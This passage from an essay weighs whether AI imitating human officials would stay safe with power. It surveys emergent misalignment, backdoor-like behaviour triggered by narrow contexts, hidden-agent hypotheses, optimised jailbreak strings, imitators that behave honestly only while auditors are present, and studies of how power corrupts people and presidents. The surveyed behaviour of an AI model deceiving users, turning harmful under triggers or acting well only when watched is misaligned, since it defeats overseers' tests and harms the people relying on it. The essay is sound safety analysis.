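The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment later tested whether they could produce it without any bad behaviour in the training data, in a study of what they called weird generalisation. Owain Evans, who leads the team, described the experiment in an interview with Qureshi (2026). They collected about 90 facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer and the kind of soup he liked, and fine-tuned a GPT model on answers containing them. They left out politics, and each fact was true of many other people. Afterwards the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler, named Hitler's mother as its own, and talked about reclaiming territory for Germany. The same method worked with American presidents, including early ones who appear much less often on the internet.

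Marks and colleagues mention two milder results from the same line of work. A model that had learned to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for instance that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator from the second Terminator film. When the researchers told it that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film takes place, it behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

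These are also tests of generalisation, and they suggest that checking training data may not be enough to make it safe. A reviewer could read all 90 facts one by one and find nothing objectionable.

Repairs may also be less effective than they look. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. Evans's team tried diluting the bad data with good data, correcting the model with further training, and giving an innocent reason for the bad behaviour. Each time, the model seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but often misbehaved again when a question resembled the original training. In one experiment, they trained a model on normal recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, its answer was freelancing, but when the question specified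 the maritime industry, its answer was to steal cargo from ships.

A permit AI with a few corrupt harbour files in its training data might be honest until somebody put it in charge of port permits. The government would probably not discover this by testing it on housing permits.

### The reader and the person

All of this looks like human reasoning about character. A well-read person who saw the 90 facts together would probably guess Hitler, and could then say what he thought about Germany's borders. Most people who learned that an adviser was secretly giving patients dangerous advice would suspect him of dishonesty in other matters.

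But a person who studied Hitler's tastes would not start introducing herself as Hitler. If a manager made the permit official approve thousands of unsafe buildings, she might become cynical or resign, but it would be very strange if she started telling strangers to rob banks. One bad assignment would hardly change her sense of who she is, and she could regard the approvals as something her manager made her do. The contrast with the models is large, though it rests on common sense rather than measurement, because none of the experiments had a human comparison group.

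The model generalises much as a human reader would when working out what a character is like, but the copying question is whether it would choose as the official herself would. Her character does not depend on what a reader would infer from her latest files, whereas a small amount of new training can replace the character an AI plays. An AI could therefore be very good at the reader's task and still be a poor copy of her. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that human ideas about character shape what these models do in new situations, but it is also evidence against relying on any particular character to last.

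The characters also come from text, and people in text differ from real people. A real doctor who gives careless advice may be a loving father and a loyal citizen, whereas the villain of a pulp thriller tends to be bad in every way. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the most influential feature, the model answered like a comically evil character. A model may therefore learn connections between traits that are stronger and cruder than the real ones.

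Fiction about AI adds to the problem. Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 continue a private thought that began by mentioning its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example in stories and essays about AI takeover. They think post-training is extremely unlikely to have rewarded such a goal. An AI that resembles fictional machines in this way is generalising from human text, but not as a human would.

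As one remedy, they suggest adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. They cite an experiment in which more pretraining text about well-behaved AIs made the assistant behave better, and more text about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to build in a desired persona from the first token. By the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of the intended values, against 49.3 per cent for ordinary pretraining, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training that elicited the persona.

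### What might lie outside the character

Even a trustworthy character would not be enough if something else in the network sometimes decided what to do. Marks and colleagues leave open whether this happens and describe a range of views. At one end, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. Researchers call this hidden agent a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction. It is similar to the actress but more alien. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, simulating the character without having any goals of its own.

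An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses which character to show. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know. In the second case, the system as a whole would deceive its users even though neither character is dishonest, so studying the characters would not reveal the deception.

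Marks and colleagues offer mild evidence against a strong hidden agent. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it continued them as if they came from a data file, just as a base model might. They see no more sign of consistent goals outside conversations than in base models, at least in typical cases. However, an agent that was only playing a part in conversations might not reveal itself outside them.

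Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will ask the Assistant a harmless question about dice, and if it lands tails, the user will ask for a program to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about the same probability.

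A hidden agent with the Assistant's preferences could explain this, but so could the Assistant's traits spreading to everything the model writes. Either way, a system that predicts coin tosses according to its character's wishes is no longer a neutral predictor of text. Evans mentions a similar result with more practical importance, in which Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not in Google or OpenAI.

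Evans guesses that most of the sophisticated planning in current models happens through personas rather than through an alien agent underneath. He makes a possible exception for cheating to obtain reward, which may reflect a motive that never became part of the Assistant's character.

That exception could grow. Reinforcement learning alone can train a network that starts from random numbers to play superhuman chess, so reward can produce planning without a persona. Marks and colleagues still expect a model to reuse the characters it already has for as long as they fit the training, since that is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They say their theory did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they report no measurement to support this impression.

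Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* makes a similar bet on personas. It concedes that enough optimisation might produce the same tendencies whatever character a model started with, and that very advanced systems might have personas too alien for human intuition. A commenter argued that the change is already under way, because reinforcement learning on long tasks lets a model see the results of its own actions. He thinks this gives the model a central character, somewhat as a person has one, even though it can still play others. If he is right, such a model may have the stable identity that was missing in the Hitler experiment, but that identity will come from tasks and rewards as well as from human writing.

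### People and models with the same lessons

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compared what people and language models learned from the same material. In its Chain Rank Task, the learner is taught an invented ranking of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy as chess players. Each lesson is a true-or-false statement about two neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and a given pair always appears in the same order. The test covers every pair in both orders. Some questions reverse a lesson ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln"), and others require the learner to combine several lessons.

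Han and McClelland included in their analysis only the 54 people, out of 72, who had learned the lessons well enough. The models were DeepSeek 67B Chat and two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. They learned either by fine-tuning or in context, with the lessons placed in the text before each question.

| | People | Fine-tuned models | Models learning in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions needed to pass 90% on the lessons | About 10 | 35 | 2 or fewer |
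| Accuracy on the lessons by the end of learning | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Accuracy on the whole test | 86–90% | 73–79% | Lower than people, higher than fine-tuning |
| Accuracy on reversed lessons | High | Chance | Not perfect |

In this small world, a perfect output match went together with poor generalisation. The fine-tuned models did better than the people on the lessons but no better than chance on the reversals. Their scores on the whole test overstate how well they generalised, because a fifth of the questions repeated the lessons. On the rest, the models averaged about 73 per cent when Einstein ranked above Presley and about 66 per cent when Presley ranked above Einstein, where guessing would give 50.

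Without being told to, 37 of the 54 people reorganised what they had learned into a complete ranking in their heads and largely relied on it during the test. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the rest. A Llama model answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland gave it the ranking in a single line, but it did not produce one by itself.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, studied the same weakness with more material, though without human participants. They used 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film that doesn't exist. For some of the celebrities, the name always came before the description. After fine-tuning on these sentences, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never picked the right name when it saw only the description.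 When it was given the same sentences in context instead, it was nearly always right. Whether the model generalised therefore depended on how it received the facts.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training material in context and write out what followed from it, then adding these conclusions to the training data. The fine-tuned model then often did at least as well as the model learning in context. A developer might do something similar for the official by writing out what her principles imply for the treasury and the police, then training on those conclusions too. But the conclusions would then come from the person or model that wrote them out.

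In these failures, fine-tuning on facts generalised too narrowly. This looks like the opposite of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice generalised far too widely. One possible explanation is that the effects of fine-tuning spread along connections the network already has. Pretraining had connected dangerous advice with villains, but nothing had connected Daphne Barrington with her film. Consistent with this, Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could reverse some facts when these belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge. If this explanation is right, honesty about permits will carry over to the offer of a whole state only to the extent that human text already connects the two.

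There are good reasons not to overstate the gap between people and models. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the fine-tuned ones had to answer immediately, whereas newer systems can usually write out their reasoning first. It is also impossible to compare people and models on pretraining, where the personas come from, because no person has read trillions of tokens.

### Centaur and human choices

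In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present a language model built to imitate human decisions and trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. They call it a "foundation model of human cognition", and much of the argument about it concerns whether good predictions justify that name.

One of the experiments is the two-step task. The player first chooses between two options. Each usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally to the other option's, and at the second stage the player may win a reward. Suppose she chooses left, ends up in the stage that usually follows right, and wins. If she repeats whatever worked, she will choose left again. If she thinks about how the game works, she will switch to right. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, and most people lean towards one or the other.

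*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, examines the model's performance on this task. Centaur predicts people's choices with an average log-loss of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for random guessing between two options. When it plays by itself, its games form a model-free cluster and a model-based cluster, as people's do. But the paper points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the model-based strategy, in which a player evaluates the first choice by considering where it leads.

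*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that Centaur could learn to predict almost any data with some statistical regularity, including data that did not come from humans. Its success in predicting human data is therefore weak evidence that it works as human minds do.

The lack of an explicit mechanism is a weaker objection than it seems, because Centaur may have learned to think ahead by itself, as Leela Chess Zero's network did. The critics are still right that predictions alone cannot show this. Predicting the choices of new players in a familiar kind of game tests only whether Centaur's outputs match people's. Testing whether it generalises as people do requires games unlike those it trained on, especially ones where a model that thinks ahead would choose differently from one that has learned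 what players usually do in such games.

The adversarial images that Dai mentioned are an older example of how such agreement can fail. Classifiers label ordinary photographs much as people do, but testing them on those photographs would not reveal that changes too slight for a person to see can make them name a completely different object.

Language models have a similar weakness. Researchers have used optimisation to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues think such a string disrupts the model's simulation of the Assistant, much as getting a novelist drunk might change what her characters do. They doubt that the model represents the Assistant as someone gibberish would persuade. They similarly explain odd mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as failures to portray a character who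 would know better.

That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a faulty portrayal of a human-like character. It also would not protect a government that had put the AI in charge of its treasury, because someone who found the right string could get the money even if the character had stayed honest.

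## What people do when they gain power

Even if an AI copied the permit official perfectly, its safety would depend on what she would do with control of the state. Nobody has ever observed a person making that choice, and the closest evidence involves smaller amounts of power. Experimenters have given students control over other students' money, and a few hundred presidents have reached the end of their legal terms with some chance of staying in office.

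The students were playing for a few dollars. For the presidents, control of a country was at stake, but most had worked hard to gain power, so their conduct may reflect the kind of person who seeks power rather than the effect of having it.

### Power assigned at random

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues chose leaders at random, so ambition did not determine who gained power. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland, made 162 of them leaders and had them play a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the others must accept the result.

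A leader with one follower started with 220 points, and the follower started with 190. The leader could leave things as they were, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points, which made the follower lose 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which made the follower lose 180. Some leaders had three followers, who split the loss between them. Everyone played anonymously, but the leaders knew that their followers were in the same room. Each leader made a single choice and earned between 12 and 21 dollars for about 15 minutes. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra points.

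| | Could take 50 points | Could take 50 or 150 points |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but these figures would also fit people whose characters had not changed. As the researchers acknowledge, taking 50 points costs each follower 20 when there are three followers and 60 when there is only one. Someone who takes money only when she gains more than any one follower loses would therefore take from three followers but not from one. The fourth option also triples the possible gain.

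Suppose a developer wants to predict what the official would do with more power. Studying her preferences carefully might be enough if they are fixed, but if power changes them, studying her while she handles permits could mislead the developer.

A second experiment, with 168 leaders, compared what people said with what they did. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked all the students what a responsible leader would choose. Only about 3 per cent picked the option that enriched the leader at the followers' expense, and everyone was told this result. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five, starting with one follower each. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third they could also take 150 extra points, worth three dollars. The other 96 kept one follower and the original options throughout.

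Nearly all the leaders had said that a responsible leader would not take the money. Of the leaders who had said so, 81 per cent of those who gained power took it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 per cent of those in the low-power group. In the group that gained power, the estimated chance that a leader took the money in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 and then 39 per cent, while in the low-power group it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent.

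Even with one follower and a prize of one dollar, about half of these students broke a rule they had just endorsed. An imitator trained only on their poll answers would have predicted almost none of this rule-breaking. But 13 of the 67 students in the high-power group who had endorsed the rule followed it in all ten rounds, though nobody would have known if they had broken it.

Games like this would also be a good test of language models. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* compared models with people in the prisoner's dilemma, where neither player has power over the other, so the result is a poor guide to how a model would act as a leader. A useful comparison would measure how much the choices change as the leader gains power, because a model could match the average in the table above and still miss the rise from 39 to 78 per cent. If an imitator had seen only leaders with one follower and three options,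 it might keep taking the money 39 per cent of the time however much power it had, which would make it a bad copy of the students but a better leader than they were.

### Which people resist

A developer choosing whom to copy would want to know whether the people who resisted taking more had something in common. Bendahan and colleagues gave their leaders a personality questionnaire beforehand. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at first, but gaining power increased their taking about as much as it did other leaders'. The researchers conclude that honesty does not protect against this effect. That conclusion is a little strong, because an experiment with 72 leaders in the high-power group could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

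In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) argue that feeling powerful goes with more selfish behaviour only in people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being a moral person is less central to their sense of who they are. When moral identity is strong, they argue, feeling powerful goes with less selfish behaviour. Their evidence comes from a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment.

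The two results may not conflict, since someone can be honest out of habit without thinking of herself as especially moral. The kind of power may also matter. DeCelles and colleagues write about the psychological experience of power. Bendahan and colleagues complain that many earlier experiments only asked people to imagine or remember having power, often with little or no money involved. They gave the leaders in their own study real control over real payments, a kind of power more relevant to the official in charge of the treasury.

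There is an old disagreement about what power does to people. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, describes evidence that power can profoundly change the person who holds it, and also that it frees people to express what was already in them. Choosing a good person to copy should work well if power mostly frees people, but if it mostly changes them, that person's good record from before they had power is a much weaker guide to how the imitator would behave.

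Some evidence suggests that power changes people's values. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the number of followers and the number of ways to divide the money, as Bendahan and colleagues had, but also examined how leaders reasoned about moral issues. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way. A person with fixed values who simply had more to gain would have no reason to change her moral reasoning, although she might do so to excuse her behaviour.

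Mead (2018) tested whether power changes people's opinion of themselves. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers told all 206 participants that they had the best score on a leadership test, then made half of them boss of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards. Everyone had received the same flattery, so any difference between the halves came from the power. The bosses became more narcissistic, and the researchers connect this with the bosses' misuse of their position.

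Power may affect people with high testosterone more strongly. In the second Swiss experiment, it affected leaders with high and low testosterone, but the effect was more than twice as large in the high-testosterone group. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a later review, also reports that high testosterone encourages the destructive side of narcissism in people with power. A large study of young adults, *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, found no link between testosterone in people's hair and how much money they shared in a dictator game. But that study did not vary people's power, so it could not show whether testosterone strengthens the effect of power. I would not use testosterone levels to choose whom to imitate.

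*Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves, so keeping people, or AIs, powerless doesn't ensure honesty.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

Presidents who reach a constitutional term limit have to choose between giving up a great deal of power and trying to keep it, and trying to keep it is common. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) collected the cases from 2000 to 2018. They found 234 terms that ended at a limit, in 106 countries, and 60 attempts to get round one. They put the share of incumbents who tried at about a third, or about half outside the strongest democracies. Their own counts give a lower overall share, about 26 per cent, and in six of the 60 cases the person who stood to benefit was a past or future president rather than the incumbent.

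Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, though some methods worked much better than others.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these leaders simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because a term limit is so clear that everyone can see when a president breaks it, which gives opponents something to unite around. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause in its constitution without amending it, but when Xi Jinping wanted the option of staying president for more than ten years, the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to change the text.

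The others failed mainly because people resisted them. Of the 15 failed amendments, 12 failed because of unexpected resistance. Four of those presidents backed down fairly quickly, and eight pressed on, often by harassing and intimidating their opponents. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had solid majorities in both chambers and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. After protesters burned part of the Congress building, he gave up in a letter to the Archbishop of Asunción. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop an attempt, whereas courts played some part in 30 per cent of the successes.

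Most presidents never tried to stay, and some of them probably could have kept power but chose not to. In Brazil, President Lula turned down a third consecutive term when his supporters proposed changing the constitution for him. But Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay and did nothing about it because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues count Rawlings among the 174 presidents who made no attempt, and they expect any president near the end of a term to work out the odds first. If half of those 174 felt as Rawlings did, the share of presidents who wanted to stay would be about 63 per cent, rather than the 26 per cent who tried. Nobody knows the true share, so the record gives only a rough minimum for how many wanted to keep power.

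Leaders may also comply with a term limit because they expect to return to office. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to respect a limit that lets them come back later. Brazil's limit allows this, and Lula won another term in 2022. That doesn't prove he was waiting to return, but the possibility makes his refusal to stay on weaker evidence of how he would have treated a permanent exit.

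More recent figures suggest that leaders are still prolonging their time in office. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report for the democracy watchdog Freedom House, count at least 36 countries whose current heads of state have changed the rules on term limits or benefited from such a change. More than 85 per cent of the presidents trying to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. El Salvador abolished its limits in July 2025, and Chad did so that October. Grothe and Vaughan do not say how many presidents could have tried to stay longer but did not, so we cannot use their figures to update the earlier rate.

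The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) reports that African leaders increasingly respected term limits between 2000 and 2015, but that the trend then reversed. Leaders of 14 countries have now held power for more than two terms after evading a limit. The reversal probably came from a change in leaders' chances of getting away with evasion, or in their sense of what other leaders were doing, since human nature can't have changed much in 2015. *Holding the Line*, from NDI, an American organisation that promotes democracy, lists six African countries where a president tried to remove the limit and failed, and gives organised citizens much of the credit in Burkina Faso and Senegal.

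So presidents' restraint depends heavily on the people around them, as Carlsmith's point about the balance of power would suggest, and copying a president would not reproduce the pressure from protesters.

### Seeking power and being changed by it

Presidents are not a random sample of people. If 3.4 per cent of people would try to outstay a term limit, and such people were ten times as likely as others to become president, they would make up about 26 per cent of presidents. If willingness to overstay did not affect who became president, the same result would require 26 per cent of all people to be willing. The presidential record is consistent with both possibilities, so we can infer little from it about the official unless we also know how people come to be presidents.

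A single career can be just as ambiguous. When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he said that Africa's problem was leaders who wanted to overstay. Parliament removed the presidential term limit in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, and he is still in office at 81. Perhaps he meant what he said and four decades of power changed him, or perhaps he said it because it was convenient for a new ruler. The difference would matter to a developer who had copied the Museveni of 1986.

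Random assignment is the best available way to address this problem, and in the Swiss experiments it shows that selection cannot be the whole explanation, because leaders who had done nothing to seek power took more money when they had more power. The leaders were business students at one university, who may think about money differently from other people, but those with more power and those with less came from the same group.

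In this respect the permit AI, which got its first powers without seeking them, is closer to the students than to the presidents. But selection could return later. If the government ran copies of several officials and gave new departments to whichever copy asked most persuasively, it would be selecting for ambition much as politics does.

### From a little power to total control

Bendahan and colleagues have a simple model of the leader's choice, which helps to show how far their results could stretch. In slightly different notation, the leader's satisfaction from taking an amount *x* is

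$$U(x) = L + l\,x - c(p)\,\max(x-n,\,0)$$

Here *L* is the money she starts with, *l* is what she gains for each unit she takes, and *n* is the norm, the amount that other people think acceptable. The last term is her discomfort at exceeding the norm. Each extra unit adds discomfort *c*(*p*), which the researchers assume falls as her power *p* grows. She exceeds the norm whenever *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). If *l* is 1 and *c*(*p*) is 1.5, she stops at the norm. If more power lowers *c*(*p*) to 0.8, she takes as much as she can.

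What she would do with total control depends on the value *c*(*p*) approaches as her power grows. If it keeps falling towards zero, everybody eventually takes everything. If it levels off above *l* for some people, those people would refuse at any level of power. We can't tell which is true from measurements at two or three levels of power, all of them tiny. The 13 students who never broke their word might refuse at any level of power, or they might have broken it for a bigger prize.

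The gain per unit may also change. Most people would find it much worse to seize a country than to take a dollar from a classmate, and guilt ought to grow with the harm. But the reward grows too, and excuses become easier to find, because a ruler can tell herself that the country needs her. A constitutional amendment lets Paul Kagame of Rwanda stay in office until 2034. He accepted another term as a duty to the people who had asked him to stay, while saying that the country did not need "an eternal leader".

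A person with total control would also have a great deal at stake and face no punishment, a combination missing from the evidence. The students faced no punishment but had almost nothing at stake, while the presidents had a great deal at stake but voters, generals and rivals could punish them.

Presidents' attempts to amend the constitution to stay in office hint at what happens as they approach that position. Sixteen proposed abolishing term limits altogether, and all of them succeeded. Another 15 asked only for an additional term, and 11 of those failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the strongest presidents ask for the most so that they don't have to return to the question later. If so, the others asked for less because they were weaker, not because they were more modest. Even the strongest presidents still needed legislators to vote and soldiers to obey.

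Death has so far limited how long anyone can rule. Paul Biya of Cameroon is 93 and has been in power for 44 years, but he cannot rule for another century. A copy might rule that long, and it would have to behave well throughout. If a ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyrant, the chance of it happening is about 26 per cent over 30 years and about 95 per cent over 300. No experiment or presidency has lasted long enough to show whether the yearly risk would fall as a secure ruler settled down or rise as she lost touch with everyone else.

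This evidence is about taking and keeping power, and it makes the first step of Cohen and Hutter's argument look weaker as a claim about what people want. It has much less to do with their second step, that very few people would accept human extinction. The students wanted a few more dollars, and the presidents wanted to keep governing, which requires a living population.

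## How far past behaviour settles choices in new situations

Evidence about what people do with power matters for the permit AI only if the AI would choose as people do. Its developers have records of past behaviour and want to predict choices that aren't in them. Researchers know a good deal about when this is possible, and a small example shows the basic difficulty.

### Two planners with the same record

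Suppose someone discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 a step, so that a payoff counts for 1 per cent less with each step of delay, and ignores everything after step 4. Option A pays 10 now. Option B pays nothing until step 5, then 3 at every step for ever. She values A at 10 and B at 0, so she takes A. A second planner uses the same discount factor but looks ahead without limit. It values B at

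$$\sum_{t=5}^{\infty} 3 \times 0.99^t = \frac{3 \times 0.99^5}{1 - 0.99} \approx 285$$

and takes B. If every choice in the training records had paid out by step 4, the two planners would have made the same choices throughout, and a billion more records of that kind would not help anyone distinguish them. This is the missing limit that worried Krueger in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, reduced to arithmetic.

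Records with later payoffs help tell the two planners apart only if those payoffs are big enough to change a decision. An option that pays 5 once, at step 5, is worth nothing to the first planner and about 4.75 to the second, but both still prefer A. Even a choice that does distinguish them may not settle how far ahead a person looks. Someone who picks B over A must look further ahead than step 4, but her horizon could be eight steps or infinite, because a planner that stops at step 8 values B at about 11 and would pick it too.

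When the records fit both planners equally well, the choice between them depends on inductive bias. Suppose that each extra binary digit in an explanation halves its starting probability, as in the theory behind Christiano's demon argument, and that the cut-off takes three digits to describe. The unlimited planner then starts out eight times as likely as the limited one, and even a billion records that fit both equally well would not change that. Records of choices between A and B would. If the person follows her plan 90 per cent of the time and slips otherwise, each choice of A favours the cut-off by 9 to 1, so two of them turn odds of 8 to 1 against it into odds of about 10 to 1 in its favour. The developers have no comparable records of how people choose when they control a whole state.

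### Wants and mistakes

A developer might try to get round this by working out what the official wants and building an AI to pursue it. Goals seem to carry over to new situations better than habits do. In an online discussion of the paper on KL penalties by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter said it would be reasonable to reward a system for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if it took some steps the commenter would never take.

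Behaviour alone does not reveal goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, the official's decisions fit every row of this table.

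| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Safe buildings | Fairly well, with some lapses |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To make exactly the decisions she makes | Perfectly |
| Dangerous buildings | Very badly, with a few lucky successes |

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such ties, also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The last row differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, so the two are about equally simple. The middle rows need only her policy and a short instruction, whereas the first must also describe her biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant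 numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how much larger.

The argument about minus signs is a proof, provided that reversing something takes little code in the chosen programming language. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is plausible but unproven. People read one another's goals every day and often agree, so the result does not show that goals are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would make it possible to infer a person's goals from behaviour.

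An imitator avoids part of the problem because it doesn't have to choose the right row. If it copies the whole policy, it acts as the official does whichever explanation is true. The danger comes when developers keep the reward function but replace the planner with a better one. If they had chosen the last row, the AI would be very good at producing dangerous buildings.

But this advantage depends on knowing her policy, and the developers know it only for permits. The four rows agree in every situation because each starts from her complete policy. Explanations based only on the permit files can agree about permits but disagree about the treasury. Her behaviour there is fairly predictable if she wants to obey the law, but not if she merely has a habit of checking for surveys. An imitator put in charge of the treasury has to extend her policy somehow, so what she wants matters again.

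### What the official knew

A good imitator can also go wrong on familiar tasks. One possibility listed in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* is that the human has information the model lacks.

Suppose 100 applications arrive without a survey, and 20 of the buildings are sound. The official phones the surveyor about each one and approves those 20. If the records omit the calls, a model minimises its log-loss by approving each such file with probability 0.2. On the next 100 such files, it will approve about 20, as she would, but only about four of those buildings will be sound. More records of the same kind would not improve its decisions.

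The AI may then treat its own guesses as evidence. The official approves an extra storey whenever she has already approved the building, because the surveyor has vouched for it. An imitator that learns this pattern will approve a building at random, then let the owner add a storey a month later because the approval is on file. Recording the phone calls would solve both problems, but recording everything a person knows when she makes a moral decision is harder.

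### Effects mistaken for causes

Extra information can make an imitator worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one has the dashboard covered in its images. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the human's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on. This mistake, in which an imitator acts on something that merely accompanies the true cause of the human's action, is called causal confusion.

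Testing the network on recordings it hasn't seen will not expose the mistake, because the light comes on whenever the human brakes in those recordings too. The mistake shows up only when the network is driving, because the light then stays off until the network brakes. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in the Atari game Pong by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. Their demonstrations were synthetic, not recordings of people. The network that could see the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored worse in the game.

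The paper also reproduces other researchers' results from training two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the networks was given the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting unseen driving | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied a good deal, so their exact ratios mean little, but the model that predicted better clearly did not drive better.

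In the permit office, the official might clip a yellow note to each file she has decided to refer. An AI trained on scans of the finished files could learn to refer those with notes, and pass every test on old files. Once it took over, nobody would add notes, so it would approve every file.

The same confusion could affect the AI's honesty. Suppose the official refuses gifts because she thinks bribery is wrong, but auditors were in the building throughout her career. "Refuse gifts" and "refuse gifts while there are auditors" fit her record equally well. She would still refuse gifts if the auditors left, but the AI might not, because it could have learned the second rule. The auditors couldn't detect this with their own tests, because they would be present during them.

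De Haan and colleagues train one network to imitate the human using any subset of the inputs, in order to find the true causes of the human's actions. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets, each of which is a hypothesis about which inputs the human responds to. They then either ask the human what she would do in the situations where the hypotheses' predictions differ most, or let the candidate imitators act and keep those that score best. Asking works well because it takes few questions. Letting the candidates act requires a reliable score and a setting where failure does little harm, so it can't be used for controlling a state.

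Other remedies rely on knowing something about the likely mistake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat the human's previous action, and its method needs no further contact with the human or the environment. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human was looking to direct the imitator's attention. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to find a coffee cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it. Gaze records might help that robot, but they wouldn't help with the auditors, since nobody can see from the official's gaze why she refuses a gift.

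Switching from imitation to learned rewards doesn't remove the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which systems learned a reward function from people's comparisons of robot behaviour. The systems confused causes with correlates even when they had many comparisons.

### Errors that build on one another

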